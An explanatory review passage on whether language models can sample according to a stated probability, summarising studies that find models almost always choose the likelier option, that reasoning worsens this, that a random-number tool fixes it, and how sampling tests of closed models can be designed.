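A prompt can state a probability for the model to follow instead of showing a mixture through examples. Yang and Zhang (2025), in *Failure to Mix*, tested such prompts on eight chat models. They asked for a single digit, "1" with a given probability and "0" otherwise, and repeated each request 100 times. When asked to give "1" with 45 per cent probability, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave it in 2 per cent of runs. All eight models nearly always gave the more probable digit, even when the requested split was 49 to 51.

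Raising Gemini's temperature to 2 made almost no difference. This would be expected if the model were already nearly certain, because a probability of 0.001 at temperature 1 rises only to about 0.03 at temperature 2.

The models often worked out the right probability but didn't use it. In one prompt, a piece of genetic data matched two genes equally well, and earlier pieces had matched gene A 1,000 times and gene B 1,500 times. All five models Yang and Zhang tested concluded that they should pick A 40 per cent of the time, but then almost always picked B. The prompt asked for overall results that reflected the true levels of both genes, and always picking B can't produce them, even though B is the better guess for any single piece of data.

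Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, found the same problem in newer models by asking each to choose between two letters with stated probabilities from 1 to 99 per cent. Reasoning made the choices more predictable. When the probabilities were unequal, Nemotron 3.5 Lightning chose the less likely letter in 1,450 of 3,840 immediate answers, but in only 46 after reasoning. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, which Foster tested only with reasoning, always chose the more likely letter, and GPT-6 Luna did so in all but 6 of 960 answers.

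Access to a random-number generator cut the models' average error across the nine requested probabilities from between 15 and 19 percentage points to between 1 and 3. The models could therefore interpret the request and carry it out when they did not have to supply the randomness themselves.

Showing models their own earlier choices did not have the same effect. When asked to choose one letter a third of the time, Gemma 4 31B chose it exactly three times in 44 of 48 sequences of ten choices. Independent choices would do so in about 12. Yang and Zhang also found that later answers in a response compensated for earlier ones. A chat model could therefore give the right proportions over a long reply without being uncertain about any single answer. Researchers testing for matching should run the prompt separately for each answer rather than ask for many at once.

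Models that fail to follow a stated probability may still be able to match a mixture of examples. A list of examples affects the next-token distribution directly, whereas with a stated probability the model has to produce random behaviour on request. In the coin experiments, for example, actual flips changed some models' next-toss probabilities far more than a stated bias did.

When Sorensen and colleagues gave models a description of the target distribution and no examples, chat models were further from the target than their base versions in 20 of 21 comparisons. The exception was Llama-3.1-8B on a task about random draws, where chat training reduced the Jensen-Shannon divergence from 0.124 to 0.086.

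### Current frontier models

None of these studies gave a current frontier model conflicting demonstrations in varying proportions. The nearest evidence comes from coin experiments and stated probabilities. In Li and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon gave old tosses almost the correct weight, while GPT-6 Sol gave a summary only 0.55 to 0.73 times the weight of the matching record. Li and colleagues could not turn off Opus 5.5's reasoning, so its result may reflect explicit counting. These results and Foster's findings suggest that a model may combine evidence accurately and still give nearly the same answer every time.

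Limited access makes a more direct test difficult. Gupta and colleagues tested only open models because they needed the probability of each outcome. Sampling from a closed model costs more, and they warn that caching, smoothing or temperature changes by the provider could distort the results. Foster had only summaries of the frontier models' reasoning and did not know all their sampling settings.

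Sampling can still answer some questions with few runs. If a model gives 3 a probability of 0.75, the chance of getting 3 in 20 separate runs is about 0.3 per cent, so 20 identical answers would be strong evidence against matching. About 600 runs would give an 80 per cent chance of distinguishing 0.75 from 0.70. Both calculations assume a temperature of 1. If the provider used 0.5 without saying so, a model that matched exactly would produce 3 in all 20 runs about 12 per cent of the time.
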